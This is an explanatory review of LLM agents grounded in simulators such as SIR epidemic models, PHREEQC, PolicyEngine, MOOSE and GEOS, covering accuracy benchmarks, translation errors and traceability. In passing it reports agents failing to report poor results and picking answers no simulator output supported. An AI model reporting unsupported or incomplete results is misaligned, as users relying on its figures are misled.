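# Grounding an LLM agent in a deterministic simulator: how it works and where it falls short

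## What it means to ground an agent in a simulator

Grounding an AI agent in a simulator divides the work of answering a numerical question. A language model interprets the question and writes the answer, while the simulator, a separate program, does the calculations. This is meant to keep the language model's guesses and imperfectly recalled facts out of the numbers the user receives. Engineers have built such systems for oil reservoirs, fluid flow, mechanical structures and business planning.

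A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece from those that its training has made likely. The same process produces both correct and invented figures, and they read equally well. An invented figure is usually called a hallucination, which *Simulation Agent* (Kleiman, Frank and colleagues, 2025) defines as fabricated or factually incorrect output. Most systems also add some randomness to the choice of each piece, controlled by a temperature setting. At low temperatures, the model favours its most probable pieces, as *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) explains. At higher temperatures, asking the same question twice can produce two different numbers.

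An agent is an LLM that can call tools, read what they return and decide what to do next. To call a tool, the LLM writes a request in a fixed format, naming a function and the values to pass to it. An ordinary program executes the function and adds the result to the text that the LLM reads next. The LLM can request only the functions that its developers have exposed. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, for instance, an LLM plays one resident in a classic simulation of neighbourhood segregation and can call two functions, one that adds to a count of similar neighbours and one that adds to a count of different neighbours.

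That LLM is part of the simulation, as in much of the research that combines LLMs with simulators. *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models* (2026) distinguishes this research, which uses the simulator as a testbed for an agent's behaviour, from research that uses the simulator as a source of evidence. A grounded agent uses the simulator for evidence, as an instrument it operates from outside.

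A simulator (or simulation engine) is a program that takes a set of inputs and computes how a modelled system behaves. A run is one execution on one set of inputs, and a report is the file where the simulator prints its results. Grounding means basing an answer on evidence from outside the language model, which here is the output of a run.

### An epidemic in a town of 100,000

A small invented case makes the arrangement concrete. The simulator is the standard SIR model of an epidemic, which sorts a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Write $s$, $i$ and $r$ for the three shares. They change over time as

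$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -\beta s i, \qquad \frac{di}{dt} = \beta s i - \gamma i, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = \gamma i.$$

Here $\beta$ is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and $\gamma$ is the rate at which infected people recover. Their ratio $R_0 = \beta/\gamma$ is the number of people the first case infects before recovering.

Infections grow as long as $\beta s$ exceeds $\gamma$, so the peak comes when $s$ has fallen to $1/R_0$. Dividing the second equation by the first gives $di/ds = -1 + 1/(R_0 s)$. Integrating that from the start, when almost everyone is susceptible, gives $i = 1 - s + \ln(s)/R_0$. At $s = 1/R_0$ the result is

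$$i_{\max} = 1 - \frac{1 + \ln R_0}{R_0}.$$

Suppose the town's health officer asks an agent how much a 25% cut in contacts would lower the peak. The agent has to work out that fewer contacts lower $\beta$ but don't change $\gamma$, and that it must run the simulator twice, once with the cut and once without.

| | Contacts unchanged | Contacts cut by 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Input: $\beta$, per day | 0.20 | 0.15 |
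| Input: $\gamma$, per day | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Input: people infected at the start | 10 | 10 |
| Resulting $R_0$ | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Output: share infected at the peak | 15.3% | 6.3% |
| Output: share ever infected | 79.7% | 58.3% |

The agent then answers that the cut would lower the peak from 15.3% of the town to 6.3%. Both figures come from the simulator's reports. If the agent had guessed by taking a quarter off 15.3%, it would have answered 11.5%, which sounds reasonable but is nearly twice the computed value.

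If the agent then concluded that the local hospital would cope, that conclusion would be unsupported because the SIR model doesn't include hospitals. An unsupported conclusion is one that no simulator output backs, whether or not it is true.

The example is easier than real cases because the peak has a formula, which a capable LLM may well recall and use to get the right answer without the simulator. Most simulators that people pay to build have no such shortcut, and the only way to learn their output for a set of inputs is to run them. The formula also lets a reader check the example's runs by hand.

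### Repeatable, correctly computed, true

A deterministic simulator gives the same output every time for the same input, software version and data files. People often take "deterministic" to mean more than that. Three properties are involved, and a simulator can have one without the next.

Determinism makes a simulator's results repeatable, though even this takes some care. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026), which tests LLMs as stand-ins for software, calls its reference programs deterministic only for fixed runtime inputs, such as the computer's clock time. *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (Lie, Møyner and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent for simulating oil reservoirs, concludes that repeating a simulation requires the generated code, all of its parameters, and the exact versions of the simulator and the software it depends on. In that study, an agent rebuilt a reservoir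 model from a written description, using the same rock statistics and the same random seed, but got different rock because it drew the random values in a different order.

A deterministic simulator can also solve its own equations inaccurately. For the epidemic with $R_0 = 2$, a crude program that advances the equations in ten-day steps returns a peak of 18.8% on every run, although the correct solution is 15.3%. Some simulators guard against this sort of error. The reservoir simulator that Lie and colleagues use finishes a run only when its errors in conserving mass are below set tolerances and its equation solver has converged. A finished run therefore gives some evidence that the results solve the equations, more than the absence of a crash alone would give.

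Even a correctly solved model may not match the real world. The SIR equations assume that every resident is equally likely to meet every other, so a perfect solution may still fail to predict what happens in a town with two schools and a care home. This modelling limitation may or may not change the decision at hand.

A run can be repeatable, correctly computed and realistic, and still simulate something other than what the user meant because the agent entered the wrong inputs. This is a translation error. Lie and colleagues stress that a plain-language description leaves many choices open, and that different choices produce simulations that are all physically valid but scientifically distinct.

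### The Simulation Agent framework

Kleiman and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC set out a general plan for agents of this kind in May 2025. They started from the problem that simulations can help businesses make decisions, but the people making those decisions often cannot operate them. Inputs may include a setting such as "choiceFunction" that takes the value 1, 2 or 3, each standing for a different algorithm, and the name does not show which is which. Outputs are also hard to use, because simulating a year in hourly steps produces tens of thousands of data points.

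The framework has five components: the simulation model, its inputs, its outputs, the AI agent and the user. The developers export the simulation model as a standalone application that a single function call can start, so several copies can run in parallel on different scenarios. The inputs are parameter files that the simulation reads when it starts, and the outputs are time series stored in several data files. The user doesn't see these files and interacts only with the agent, in ordinary language.

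The agent, in the first version, was OpenAI's GPT-4o with tools for three jobs.

*Modify inputs* changes one value per call, so a request that changes several parameters takes several calls. The LLM names the file, the field or cell, and the new value. For the health officer's question, it would name the file of disease parameters, the field for $\beta$, and 0.15. The LLM needs to know what each field means to use the tool sensibly, so the developers explain the fields in the tool descriptions and in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the LLM reads before any conversation.

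*Run simulation* starts the application. No language model is involved from then until the application writes its output files.

*Interpret outputs* is a set of post-processing tools. Kleiman and colleagues found that giving the LLM the raw data was ineffective because there was too much of it and the columns had too little context. One tool therefore condenses the files into a short structured summary of key figures, which the LLM uses to answer. In the epidemic case, the summary might include the peak share infected and the share ever infected, but leave out the several hundred daily values behind them. What the LLM can report correctly therefore depends on what the tool's developers chose to include in the summary.

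The system prompt also describes the simulation's internal workings, including its important relationships and causal loops. Kleiman and colleagues consider this one of the framework's strengths because it lets the agent connect a result to the mechanism behind it. However, the agent can also explain *why* a figure moved using only the developers' description and the LLM's reading of it, without a run that tested the explanation.

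Their central claim is that the LLM serves as "an interface and interpreter, not as the source of truth" about the modelled system. Lie and colleagues divide the labour in almost the same way for their reservoir agent, which writes simulation code, whereas the PwC agent edits fields. They treat the simulator as the authority on the physics and the agent as "translator and orchestrator", and they leave a human responsible for the concepts.

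The claim is a fair description of the design, but Kleiman and colleagues had no results to support it when they made it. They report no quantitative evaluation, such as accuracy figures or a comparison with an LLM working alone. They acknowledge this gap and call for measurements of prediction accuracy, decision support and how efficiently people work with the system. The three tools let an LLM answer from a simulation, but they don't force it to run one or to report the output faithfully.

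### Earlier systems

Grounding a language model in a simulator predates the agents that now do it. In October 2022, *Mind's Eye* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2022) connected language models to MuJoCo, which simulates the motion of physical objects. Its standard example concerned two baseballs of different weights released from the same height. GPT-3 answered that the heavier one would land first. In Mind's Eye, a small model trained for the task translated the question into a scene file, MuJoCo ran the scene, and a script turned the outcome into a one-line hint that the two balls had the same acceleration. Given this hint, the language model answered correctly. Across 39 kinds of physics question, accuracy rose by an average of 27.9 percentage points when the model had no worked examples. The answer key also came from a physics engine, so the test measured agreement with simulated physics, which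 is close enough to real physics for falling baseballs.

A month later, *PAL* (program-aided language models; Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) applied the same division of work to school mathematics. The model wrote a short Python program instead of a worked solution, and the Python interpreter computed the answer. To see why models fail without the interpreter, Gao and colleagues replaced numbers in word problems with much larger ones, and the accuracy of a model reasoning in prose fell sharply. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the written reasoning was nearly identical before and after the change, and the error was in the arithmetic.

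Mind's Eye went from question to hint to answer in one fixed pass, and PAL executed its program once, at the end. An agent can look at a result and run the simulator again if it needs to.

### Why the model does not simulate in its head

An LLM's training data includes a great deal of text about epidemics, reservoirs and falling objects, so it could in principle predict a simulator's output without running it. Several groups have measured how well this works.

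Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, gave GPT-4 the complete state of a simple text game, the player's action and the rules, and asked for the next state. In one game the player turns on a tap, and the cup in the sink should then fill with water. On steps where something changed, GPT-4 got the whole new state right at most 59.9% of the time. It did better on direct effects of the action (the tap is on), with a best score of 77.1%, than on what the world then does by itself (the cup fills), where its best score was 49.7%. Errors were concentrated in steps that needed arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, such as those involving temperature. Wang, Todd and colleagues calculate that at 59.9% accuracy per step, accuracy falls below 1% after ten steps. This assumes that errors are independent and never cancel, but accuracy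 would almost certainly still fall as steps accumulate, and an epidemic simulation that advances one day at a time takes several hundred steps.

Liu, Hui and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with seven models newer than GPT-4, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They made the task easier by letting the models read the code that the real software would execute. When an action changed nothing, the models were almost always right. When it did change something, they predicted the correct new state in only 10% to 23% of cases. These errors would be hard for a user to spot because the visible reply was often correct. When an action changed three or more fields and the predicted state was wrong, four of the models still produced exactly the right message to the user in 50% to 64% of cases. The scores are harsh because the models answered without first reasoning step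 by step, and because a few fields, such as timestamps, are impossible to predict without executing the code.

*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested how well eight recent models could predict changes in small deterministic worlds further ahead in time. It checked each predicted change against the engine's own calculation. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model predicts more of the real changes and fewer false ones. With the rules spelled out, the better models scored around 0.7. When the processes were described only in general terms, all eight fell to between 0.03 and 0.15 on exact values, but scored 0.28 to 0.50 on which rules would take effect. No model scored above 0.23 at predicting the state 48 time units ahead. Neither this test nor the previous one included the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

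An LLM can predict a particular world much better after training on it. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given three examples, correctly predicted the next state of a household game called ALFWorld 77% of the time. A far smaller model with 7 billion parameters reached 99.9% after training on records of that game. The trained model was less accurate in more open-ended settings, at 79% for a shopping website and 49% for the replies of assorted software tools. This is the best evidence that an LLM can be a good simulator, but the training took 40,000 recorded play-throughs of the household game, so the real simulator had to exist and run first.

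An imitation is good enough for some jobs. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses an LLM to simulate real tools while another model practises calling them. If the simulated weather service reports light rain in Seattle on a dry day, little harm follows, because the model is only learning to pass the right city and date and read the reply properly. The health officer, however, is asking for the number itself, so it has to be right. Learned world models, the neural networks that generate video or playable scenes, have a similar weakness as instruments. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of the field, finds them still well behind traditional simulators in precise control, detail of reported state, and verifiability of output.

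Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, asked what an agent gains by imagining outcomes before it acts. They used ALFWorld again, because a planning program can work out the best action at each step. At each of 1,590 decisions, an LLM scored four possible actions, each with a note beside it. The note sometimes gave the action's true result, taken from the game, and sometimes the LLM's own prediction. True results raised the share of correct choices by 8 to 11 percentage points in all three models tested. The models' own predictions changed it by at most 1.2 points, and slightly lowered it for two of the three.

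Over whole games, by contrast, self-simulation raised Qwen-27B's success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, as much as true results did (88.8%). Yet about two thirds of the objects that the agent went looking for because of its own predictions were not where it had imagined them. A note that made no predictions and only repeated what the agent had last seen in each place produced 6.0 points of the 9.0-point gain. Chen and Chen conclude that the imagined outcomes worked as reminders, putting information already in the model's history next to the choice it was making.

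The evidence covers three open models looking one step ahead in one household game, and larger models may behave differently. The smallest model, Llama-8B, gained nothing from its own predictions, but its accuracy rose by 5.0 points when it read Qwen-27B's predictions for the same actions. Unlike Llama's own predictions, Qwen's showed which actions would fail.

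## How much simulator access improves accuracy

Asking a model the same questions with and without a simulator is a direct way to measure how much the simulator improves accuracy. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of this kind. It tested six models on 200 four-option questions about water chemistry. The questions come from 21 scenarios that experts wrote for PHREEQC, an open-source simulator that calculates, for example, how acidic a solution becomes as a mineral dissolves in it. Geochemists use PHREEQC to study polluted groundwater and mineral buildup in geothermal wells. It is deterministic given the same input file and database of chemical constants.

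With the simulator, each agent had four tools, for writing files, reading files, listing files and running PHREEQC. The agent received the question in words, so it had to write the simulator's input file itself, run it, find the right number in the report and save a letter from A to D as its answer. It had at most 24 steps, and a missing answer counted as wrong. For most of the models, a typical question took seven or eight steps and one PHREEQC run. Without the simulator, the model saw only the question and either answered at once or reasoned in writing first (chain of thought).

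| Model | Answering at once | Reasoning first | With PHREEQC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 43.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0% | 38.0% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 35.0% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 34.5% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 35.0% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 38.5% | 40.5% | 23.5% |

Without PHREEQC, no model got more than 43% right, and always answering A would have scored 31.5%. Written reasoning made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 140 times as much text and gained 6 points, while GPT-5.1 produced 29 times as much and lost 4. With PHREEQC, five of the six models scored 15.0 to 41.5 points higher than their better score without it. Many of the questions share a scenario, so they are not 200 independent tests, but that doesn't explain a gap this wide. Zhang and colleagues recalculated the uncertainty by scenario and got ranges for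 Opus's accuracy of 77% to 92% with the simulator and 37% to 53% without it.

GPT-5.4 scored 18.5 points higher than GPT-5.1 when both used the simulator, PHREEQC, but no higher when neither did. The newer model's advantage came from operating the simulator better.

Gemini 3 Flash Preview is the exception, because tool access lowered its score by 17 points. It submitted a readable answer to only 50 of the 200 questions, though 47 of those were right. It ran out of steps on 117 questions, largely because it had to open the simulator's report piece by piece, typically making nine reads per question. When the tool pasted the report into the conversation instead, Gemini's score rose to 47.0%.

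The size of the gain also depends on the software that connects the model to its tools. On 50 randomly chosen questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80% in the researchers' software and 60% in Anthropic's command-line agent, Claude Code. GPT-5.4 rose from 72% in the researchers' software to 86% in OpenAI's Codex, although Codex also used a reasoning setting that the researchers' software did not. A figure such as "72.5% with the simulator" is therefore a result for a particular combination of model, tools and step limit.

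### Lost answers and lucky guesses

Zhang and colleagues also compared the two conditions question by question. A question is *kept* if the model was right both with and without the simulator, *gained* if it was right only with the simulator, and *lost* if it was right only without it. Retention is the number kept divided by the number kept plus the number lost. Opus kept 70 questions and lost 14, for a retention of 83.3% (70/84). Across the five models whose accuracy improved with the simulator, retention ranged from 56.4% to 86.5%.

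The paper concludes from these figures that tool use is "never purely additive". It says that adding the tool makes the weaker GPT models get tasks wrong that they could already do. If so, developers have reason to worry about giving a simulator to a model that can sometimes manage without one.

But that reading assumes that a model knew the answer whenever it picked the right option. On a four-option test it can also pick the right option by luck. A lucky guess says nothing about whether the model can solve the same question with PHREEQC. If the unaided right answers were all luck, a model would do equally well with the simulator on the questions it had guessed right and on those it had guessed wrong. Zhang and colleagues do not report this comparison, but it follows from their counts by simple arithmetic:

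| Model | Kept | Lost | Gained | Accuracy with PHREEQC where the unaided answer was right (retention) | Accuracy with PHREEQC where the unaided answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 10 | 104 | 86.5% | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70 | 14 | 97 | 83.3% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 19 | 110 | 64.8% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 24 | 77 | 56.4% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46 | 32 | 62 | 59.0% | 50.8% |

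The last two columns are close, and the differences go in both directions. If answers were lost purely by chance, the five models would have lost about 102 in total, and they actually lost 99. So retention here measures roughly the same thing as the model's overall accuracy with the tool.

Other evidence also points to guessing. Without the simulator, GPT-5.4 chose option B 109 times, though B was right only 47 times, and Sonnet chose C 101 times, though C was right only 48 times. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by most of the same group, removed the options and asked GPT-5.4 for the number itself. With PHREEQC, GPT-5.4 answered 59.3% of 145 questions correctly. Without it, GPT-5.4 got two right (1.4%) when answering at once and four (2.8%) after reasoning.

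Some losses would also occur even if the tools stayed the same. In the original study, GPT-5.1 answered the 200 questions four times with the same set-up, and on 118 of them it was right in some runs and wrong in others. Based on those counts, a question it got right in one run would be wrong in another about a third of the time. The loss rate was not much higher when the simulator was added, with 41% of the questions it had got right without the simulator becoming wrong.

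Luck probably doesn't explain all the losses. Opus at 42% and GPT-5.1 at 39% are well above the 25% expected from blind guessing, so they must have been able to answer some questions or rule out some options, and they may have lost a few of those questions. A better test would ask each question several times without the simulator, shuffling the options each time. A model that can answer a question without guessing should get it right every time, so a loss on such a question would be hard to attribute to luck.

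### What the questions measure

The multiple-choice options are usually very close together. For example, a question about the pH of pure water after a little sulphuric acid is added has the options 2.745, 2.748, 2.750 and 2.751, so a model that correctly estimates "about 2.75" still has to guess. The version without options is almost as strict, since most answers must be within about half a unit of the last printed digit. The gain of up to 41.5 points therefore reflects more answers that are precise enough to count as correct, and doesn't show how far off the unaided answers were. Simulator access might help very little if someone only wanted to know whether the water had become strongly acidic.

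A test this sensitive also needs sound questions, and many of these were flawed. In the follow-up, Zhang and colleagues re-ran all 200 in PHREEQC and kept the 158 whose printed result matched the keyed option exactly and matched no other. Of the 42 they dropped, nine left out units, three were missing the sentence that asks the question, and three asked for an amount in moles when the key was a concentration. Only one had a plainly wrong key.

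The largest group was 17 questions about quantities that changed when the researchers changed the solver's settings, such as how closely it must converge. The digit that separates the answer options depends on these settings, which are missing from the questions, so the deterministic simulator's answers were repeatable but not meaningful.

The audit did not change the ranking of the models. On the 158 remaining questions, Sonnet scored 91.8% with PHREEQC, Opus 87.3%, GPT-5.4 75.3%, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 57.0% each, and Gemini 27.8%. All six scores rose because sound answers to the faulty questions had been marked wrong. The faults had affected strong and weak models alike, and the researchers chose which questions to drop without looking at any model's results. For the five models that had shown gains before the audit, the gains over the better unaided score barely changed, and now ranged from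 15.8 to 45.6 percentage points.

For comparison, a person with eight years' experience of PHREEQC worked through 75 of the checked questions with the simulator. They got 60 right and 2 wrong, and declined to answer 13 because the simulation matched none of the options. On the same questions, Sonnet got 68 right and Opus 64. The agents could not decline, so some of their right answers may be guesses, but the two Claude models were at least in the same range as an experienced user.

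### Taxes and power grids

Tax calculation, like geochemistry, has explicit rules that an existing program can apply. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, July 2025) found that the best models computed fewer than a third of US federal income tax returns correctly, even with simplified cases and all the necessary information. The models misused tax tables, made arithmetic errors and misjudged eligibility.

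A comparison from February 2026 seems to show that a simulator removes such errors entirely. *PolicyBench v2*, by the developer MaxGhenis (2026), tested three models with and without PolicyEngine, a simulator of tax and benefit rules. The test covered 100 invented households and 14 outputs, including income tax, food assistance and state tax. Without the simulator, Claude Opus 4.6 came within 10% of the right figure in 70.8% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 62.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 61.9%. With it, all three scored 100%, with an average error of zero dollars.

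The 100% result is much weaker evidence than it looks, as the project's change log shows. At first the test extracted a number from each model's written reply, but it often picked up the household's income instead of the answer. MaxGhenis fixed this by scoring the simulator's output directly, so a model that misreported the figure to the user would still have scored full marks. If a model called the tool without describing the household, the test software filled in a household for it. PolicyEngine also produced the answer key. The test therefore comes close to comparing PolicyEngine with itself, and it misses most of the ways a grounded agent could go wrong.

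The unaided scores are more informative because the models had to produce the figures themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6, added to the test later, scored 72.3% unaided, over ten points higher than Sonnet 4.5. The current public release, PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench*, tests only the unaided condition and describes its answer key as PolicyEngine's output, "not administrative truth".

Power-grid researchers have designed a test that avoids some of these problems. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) tests Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on power-flow calculations, which find the voltages in a network and the power on each line for a given pattern of supply and demand. The calculations use standard test networks with 14 to 118 connection points. In one condition the model has only the network data in its prompt, and in the other it can call PandaPower, an established solver. The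 measures include the average error in megawatts on each line, so unlike the geochemistry questions, the test can distinguish a near miss from a wild guess. *VeraGrid-Agent* (2026) instead uses 150 multiple-choice questions about solved networks, so a lucky guess again counts as a right answer.

### Whether the newest models still need a simulator

The models in the PHREEQC study are no longer the strongest available. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested newer ones on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of under $3 per problem, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. With web search switched off, each solved 46. In several cases where the researchers first marked Astra wrong, the error was in the experts' solution.

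These scores cannot show whether the best models can now do without outside computation, because the agents could write and run programs in both conditions. Only web access differed. Several of the problems call for a numerical solution. One asks about disturbances in a fluid flowing over a flat plate. An agent following the expected method would write its own simulator, which divides the space above the plate into a three-dimensional grid and solves the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion step by step in time.

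The results suggest that a strong agent can often manage without a *ready-made* simulator when a problem is well posed and the equations are in the published literature. Because removing web search had little effect, Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of that literature. They graded only final answers and ran each agent once per condition, but a score of 49 out of 50 leaves little doubt that accuracy was generally high.

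However, many simulators contain data as well as equations. PHREEQC's figures depend on its database of chemical constants, PolicyEngine's on this year's tax rules, and a utility's grid model on the equipment the utility owns. An LLM cannot derive these facts by reasoning, though it may have memorised the public ones. The PHREEQC comparison does not separate the benefit of having the data from the benefit of running code, because the unaided models could do neither. Testing an agent with the database and a programming language, but without PHREEQC, would show how much of the gain comes from the simulator itself. Neither of the two PHREEQC studies includes this test, which is the most important comparison for the models of late 2026.

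The closest evidence is again from tax. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, gives agents official tax guidance, an empty tax-return workbook and tools to inspect and edit it, but none of the listed tools is a tax simulator. The agents must ask a simulated taxpayer for any missing facts. After evaluating nine models, DAPLab concludes that tax filing remains challenging. Part of the difficulty may be asking the taxpayer for the right facts, which a tax simulator would not help with.

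### Accuracy and traceability

Besides better accuracy, the other reason to attach a simulator is traceability, which means that someone can find the run behind a number, see its inputs and repeat it. *Grid-Orch* (2026), which connects an LLM to a simulator of local electricity networks, presents traceability as a main benefit of its design, in which each step of an analysis corresponds to a particular tool call with inputs and outputs in a fixed format.

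This benefit does not shrink as models improve. If a model could answer 98% of a health officer's questions about an epidemic correctly without running anything, the officer still couldn't tell which 2% were wrong without running the simulator. A program that the agent writes is only a partial substitute. The officer can save and rerun it, but somebody has to check the program as well as its inputs, while an established simulator has usually had many users to find its faults.

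A correct answer is not always traceable to the simulator's output. In the PHREEQC follow-up, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt and re-ran all 11,007 simulator calls that the agents had made, which was possible only because PHREEQC is deterministic. They then checked whether the correct value had appeared in anything the agent read. For the Claude and GPT agents, that value appeared for 69% to 95% of correct numerical answers, depending on the model and set-up. For most of the other correct answers, the simulation had produced none of the four options and the agent had picked the nearest one, which raised the accuracy score even though no simulator output supported the answer.

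A wrong answer can still be traceable. If an agent enters the wrong infection rate, the resulting peak is wrong, but anyone who reads the input file can find the mistake. Accuracy scores give no credit for this traceability. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) tries to score it in grid studies, where agents look for pairs of simultaneous equipment failures that a network could not withstand. It limits the number of validation runs and judges agents by whether the claims they back with tool results hold up under a hidden engineering check, "not by how convincing their text appears".

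## Translating a request into simulator inputs

Even when the simulator calculates perfectly, a translation error can make the answer wrong. Suppose the agent in the epidemic example enters "cut contacts by 25%" as "cut contacts to 25%". It sets $\beta$ to 0.05 per day, a quarter of the original value, instead of three quarters, or 0.15. $R_0$ is then 0.5, so the disease dies out after infecting about 20 residents, including the 10 who had it at the start. The simulator gives no error message, because 0.05 is a possible infection rate. The agent tells the health officer that the cut would prevent an outbreak, but in the correct run 58.3% of the town catches the disease.

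The officer also didn't say how long the cut would last. In the original run, it lasted for the whole epidemic. If residents went back to normal after 60 days, only about 0.6% of the town would have caught the disease by then, and the later peak would reach 15.3%, the same to one decimal place as with no cut. Both runs are reasonable interpretations of the question, so the agent has to pick one or ask.

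### What the agent has to specify

*SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin et al., 2026) divides the specification of a simulation into nine parts: the objective, geometry, governing physics, material properties, boundary conditions (what happens at the edges of the modelled region), initial conditions, numerical settings such as the time step, desired outputs, and software-specific settings. A model of wind around buildings needs nearly all of these, while the epidemic needs only a few: two rates, the number infected at the start, a duration, and the peak share as an output.

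The agent must take particular care to convert units and assign each value to the right layer. Geologists usually give permeability, a measure of how easily fluid flows through rock, in millidarcies, while a simulator may expect square metres. If the agent assigned a permeability that is normal for gas-storing rock to the layer that seals the gas in, the simulated gas would leak.

Sometimes an agent chooses the wrong setting because of how the request is worded. Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, tested an agent that writes scripts for LAMMPS, which simulates the motion of atoms. The agent had to measure how far lithium ions spread through a battery fluid, and its instructions mentioned removing the momentum of the whole system's centre of mass. The LAMMPS command for measuring spread has an option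 called "com", for centre of mass, and the agent switched it on. But that option subtracts the movement of the lithium ions' own centre instead, which silently makes the result wrong. Of 100 scripts, 99 failed, all for this reason. When a stronger model marked the relevant passages of the manual for the agent, 66 of 100 passed.

Park and colleagues sort errors by how they show up. If a user asks for a time step of 2 femtoseconds and the agent enters 1, the run is slower but still valid, which they call a benign error. If the agent enters 10, the simulation crashes, which is a loud error. If it enters 3, the simulation finishes and gives plausible but wrong numbers, which is a silent error. The simulated epidemic that never happens is also a silent error.

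### How often a completed run is the wrong one

In *Talking to your simulator*, on lessons from building their oil-reservoir agent JutulGPT, Lie, Torben and colleagues (2026) warn that a simulation can be "syntactically valid, numerically convergent, and still answer the wrong question". For example, it can converge even if the wells are not where the user wanted them. Developers often judge a generated simulation by whether it runs, which would not reveal this error.

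Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, measured how often this happens with MOOSE, an open-source simulator for problems that combine several kinds of physics. They wrote 220 requests that described the equations, coefficients and conditions in technical language, and an expert wrote a reference input file for each. Each physics object in a MOOSE input file adds a known term to the equations, so a program can determine which equations the file encodes without running it and compare them with the expert's.

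Of the input files that ran, 41% of those written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 contradicted the expert's version on at least one point, compared with 59% for GPT-5.4 and 60% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The most common errors were wrong coefficients and boundary conditions. Among newer models, the rate ranged from 30% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 68% for GPT-6 Sol, although these two also had to write down their understanding of the request first.

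When Song and colleagues solved a subset of the problems, 56 of the 63 files with these contradictions gave a solution more than 1% away from the expert's, compared with 6 of the 48 files that passed every check. The median error of the contradicting files was nearly twice the size of the correct solution. The rates probably overstate the problem for a full agent, because each file came from a single attempt and the GPT models ran with reasoning switched off.

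Tests in fluid dynamics show a similar gap. In *CFDLLMBench* (2025), the best agent scored 0.836 out of 1 for producing simulations that execute, but succeeded on only 34% of the basic tasks because its results were physically inaccurate. In *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 30 tasks about wind around buildings. Half of the tasks compared runs that had to differ in only one respect, as the health officer's two runs do. The agent delivered complete, well-organised files on 28 tasks, but earned credit for its numbers on only 6. Adding software that checked the fixed conditions, records and results during the work raised the number of tasks earning that credit to 17. These scores reflect more than translation errors, since an agent could also lose credit for saving its raw data badly.

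The best figures for agents that can revise their work come from Park and colleagues, who ran their full system 30 times on the lithium problem and found silent errors in 4 runs. A single agent with the same instructions and tools made silent errors in 12 of 30 runs. Some of these errors came from misreading intermediate data or failing to report a poor result, so again the counts include more than translation errors.

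### The GEOS experiments

In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) studied translation in more detail. They built an agent around GEOS, a simulator of fluid flow and rock deformation underground, and tested it on storing carbon dioxide in deep rock. A GEOS input file is a text file of nested elements, each with attributes that hold its settings. The version they used has about 275 element types and nearly 3,000 attributes. Both change between releases, so an LLM can easily write a plausible file in syntax that GEOS no longer accepts.

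Taverniers and colleagues describe four ways in which LLM-written inputs fail:

- The LLM writes something that the simulator cannot accept.
- It combines valid parts into a set-up that is physically inconsistent or differs from the request.
- It corrects one fault and damages something that worked.
- Its errors go unnoticed because the simulation completes.

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote input files for two problems: a plume of carbon dioxide rising through rock, and a pair of wells moving fluid between them. It made 80 attempts, 20 under each of four conditions. An attempt was accepted only if, without human help, the simulation finished, passed the physics checks and matched the request.

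| Help given | Structurally valid files | Accepted results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Documentation, working examples and written instructions | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The above, plus automatic correction of the file's structure | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The above, plus rule-based construction of the physical set-up | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

With documentation, the model wrote files in the right format, but their contents were still wrong. In the third condition, none of the ten plume files reproduced the requested starting pressure and temperature. Nine of the ten well files set the well pressures wrongly relative to the surrounding rock, and the tenth broke a pressure limit. These values have to be calculated. The pressure at a given depth, for example, depends on the density of the salty water above it. In rule-based construction, the LLM extracts the requested parameters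 and ordinary code does these calculations.

The structural corrections also mattered, although adding them alone changed nothing in the table. When Taverniers and colleagues reran 20 saved files with rule-based construction but without the corrections, only 9 passed.

The developers wrote their rules with these two problems in mind and had not yet tested them on problems held back for that purpose. The score of 20 out of 20 is therefore good evidence that rules can fix errors engineers already know about, but it gives little idea of how the agent would do on an unfamiliar request.

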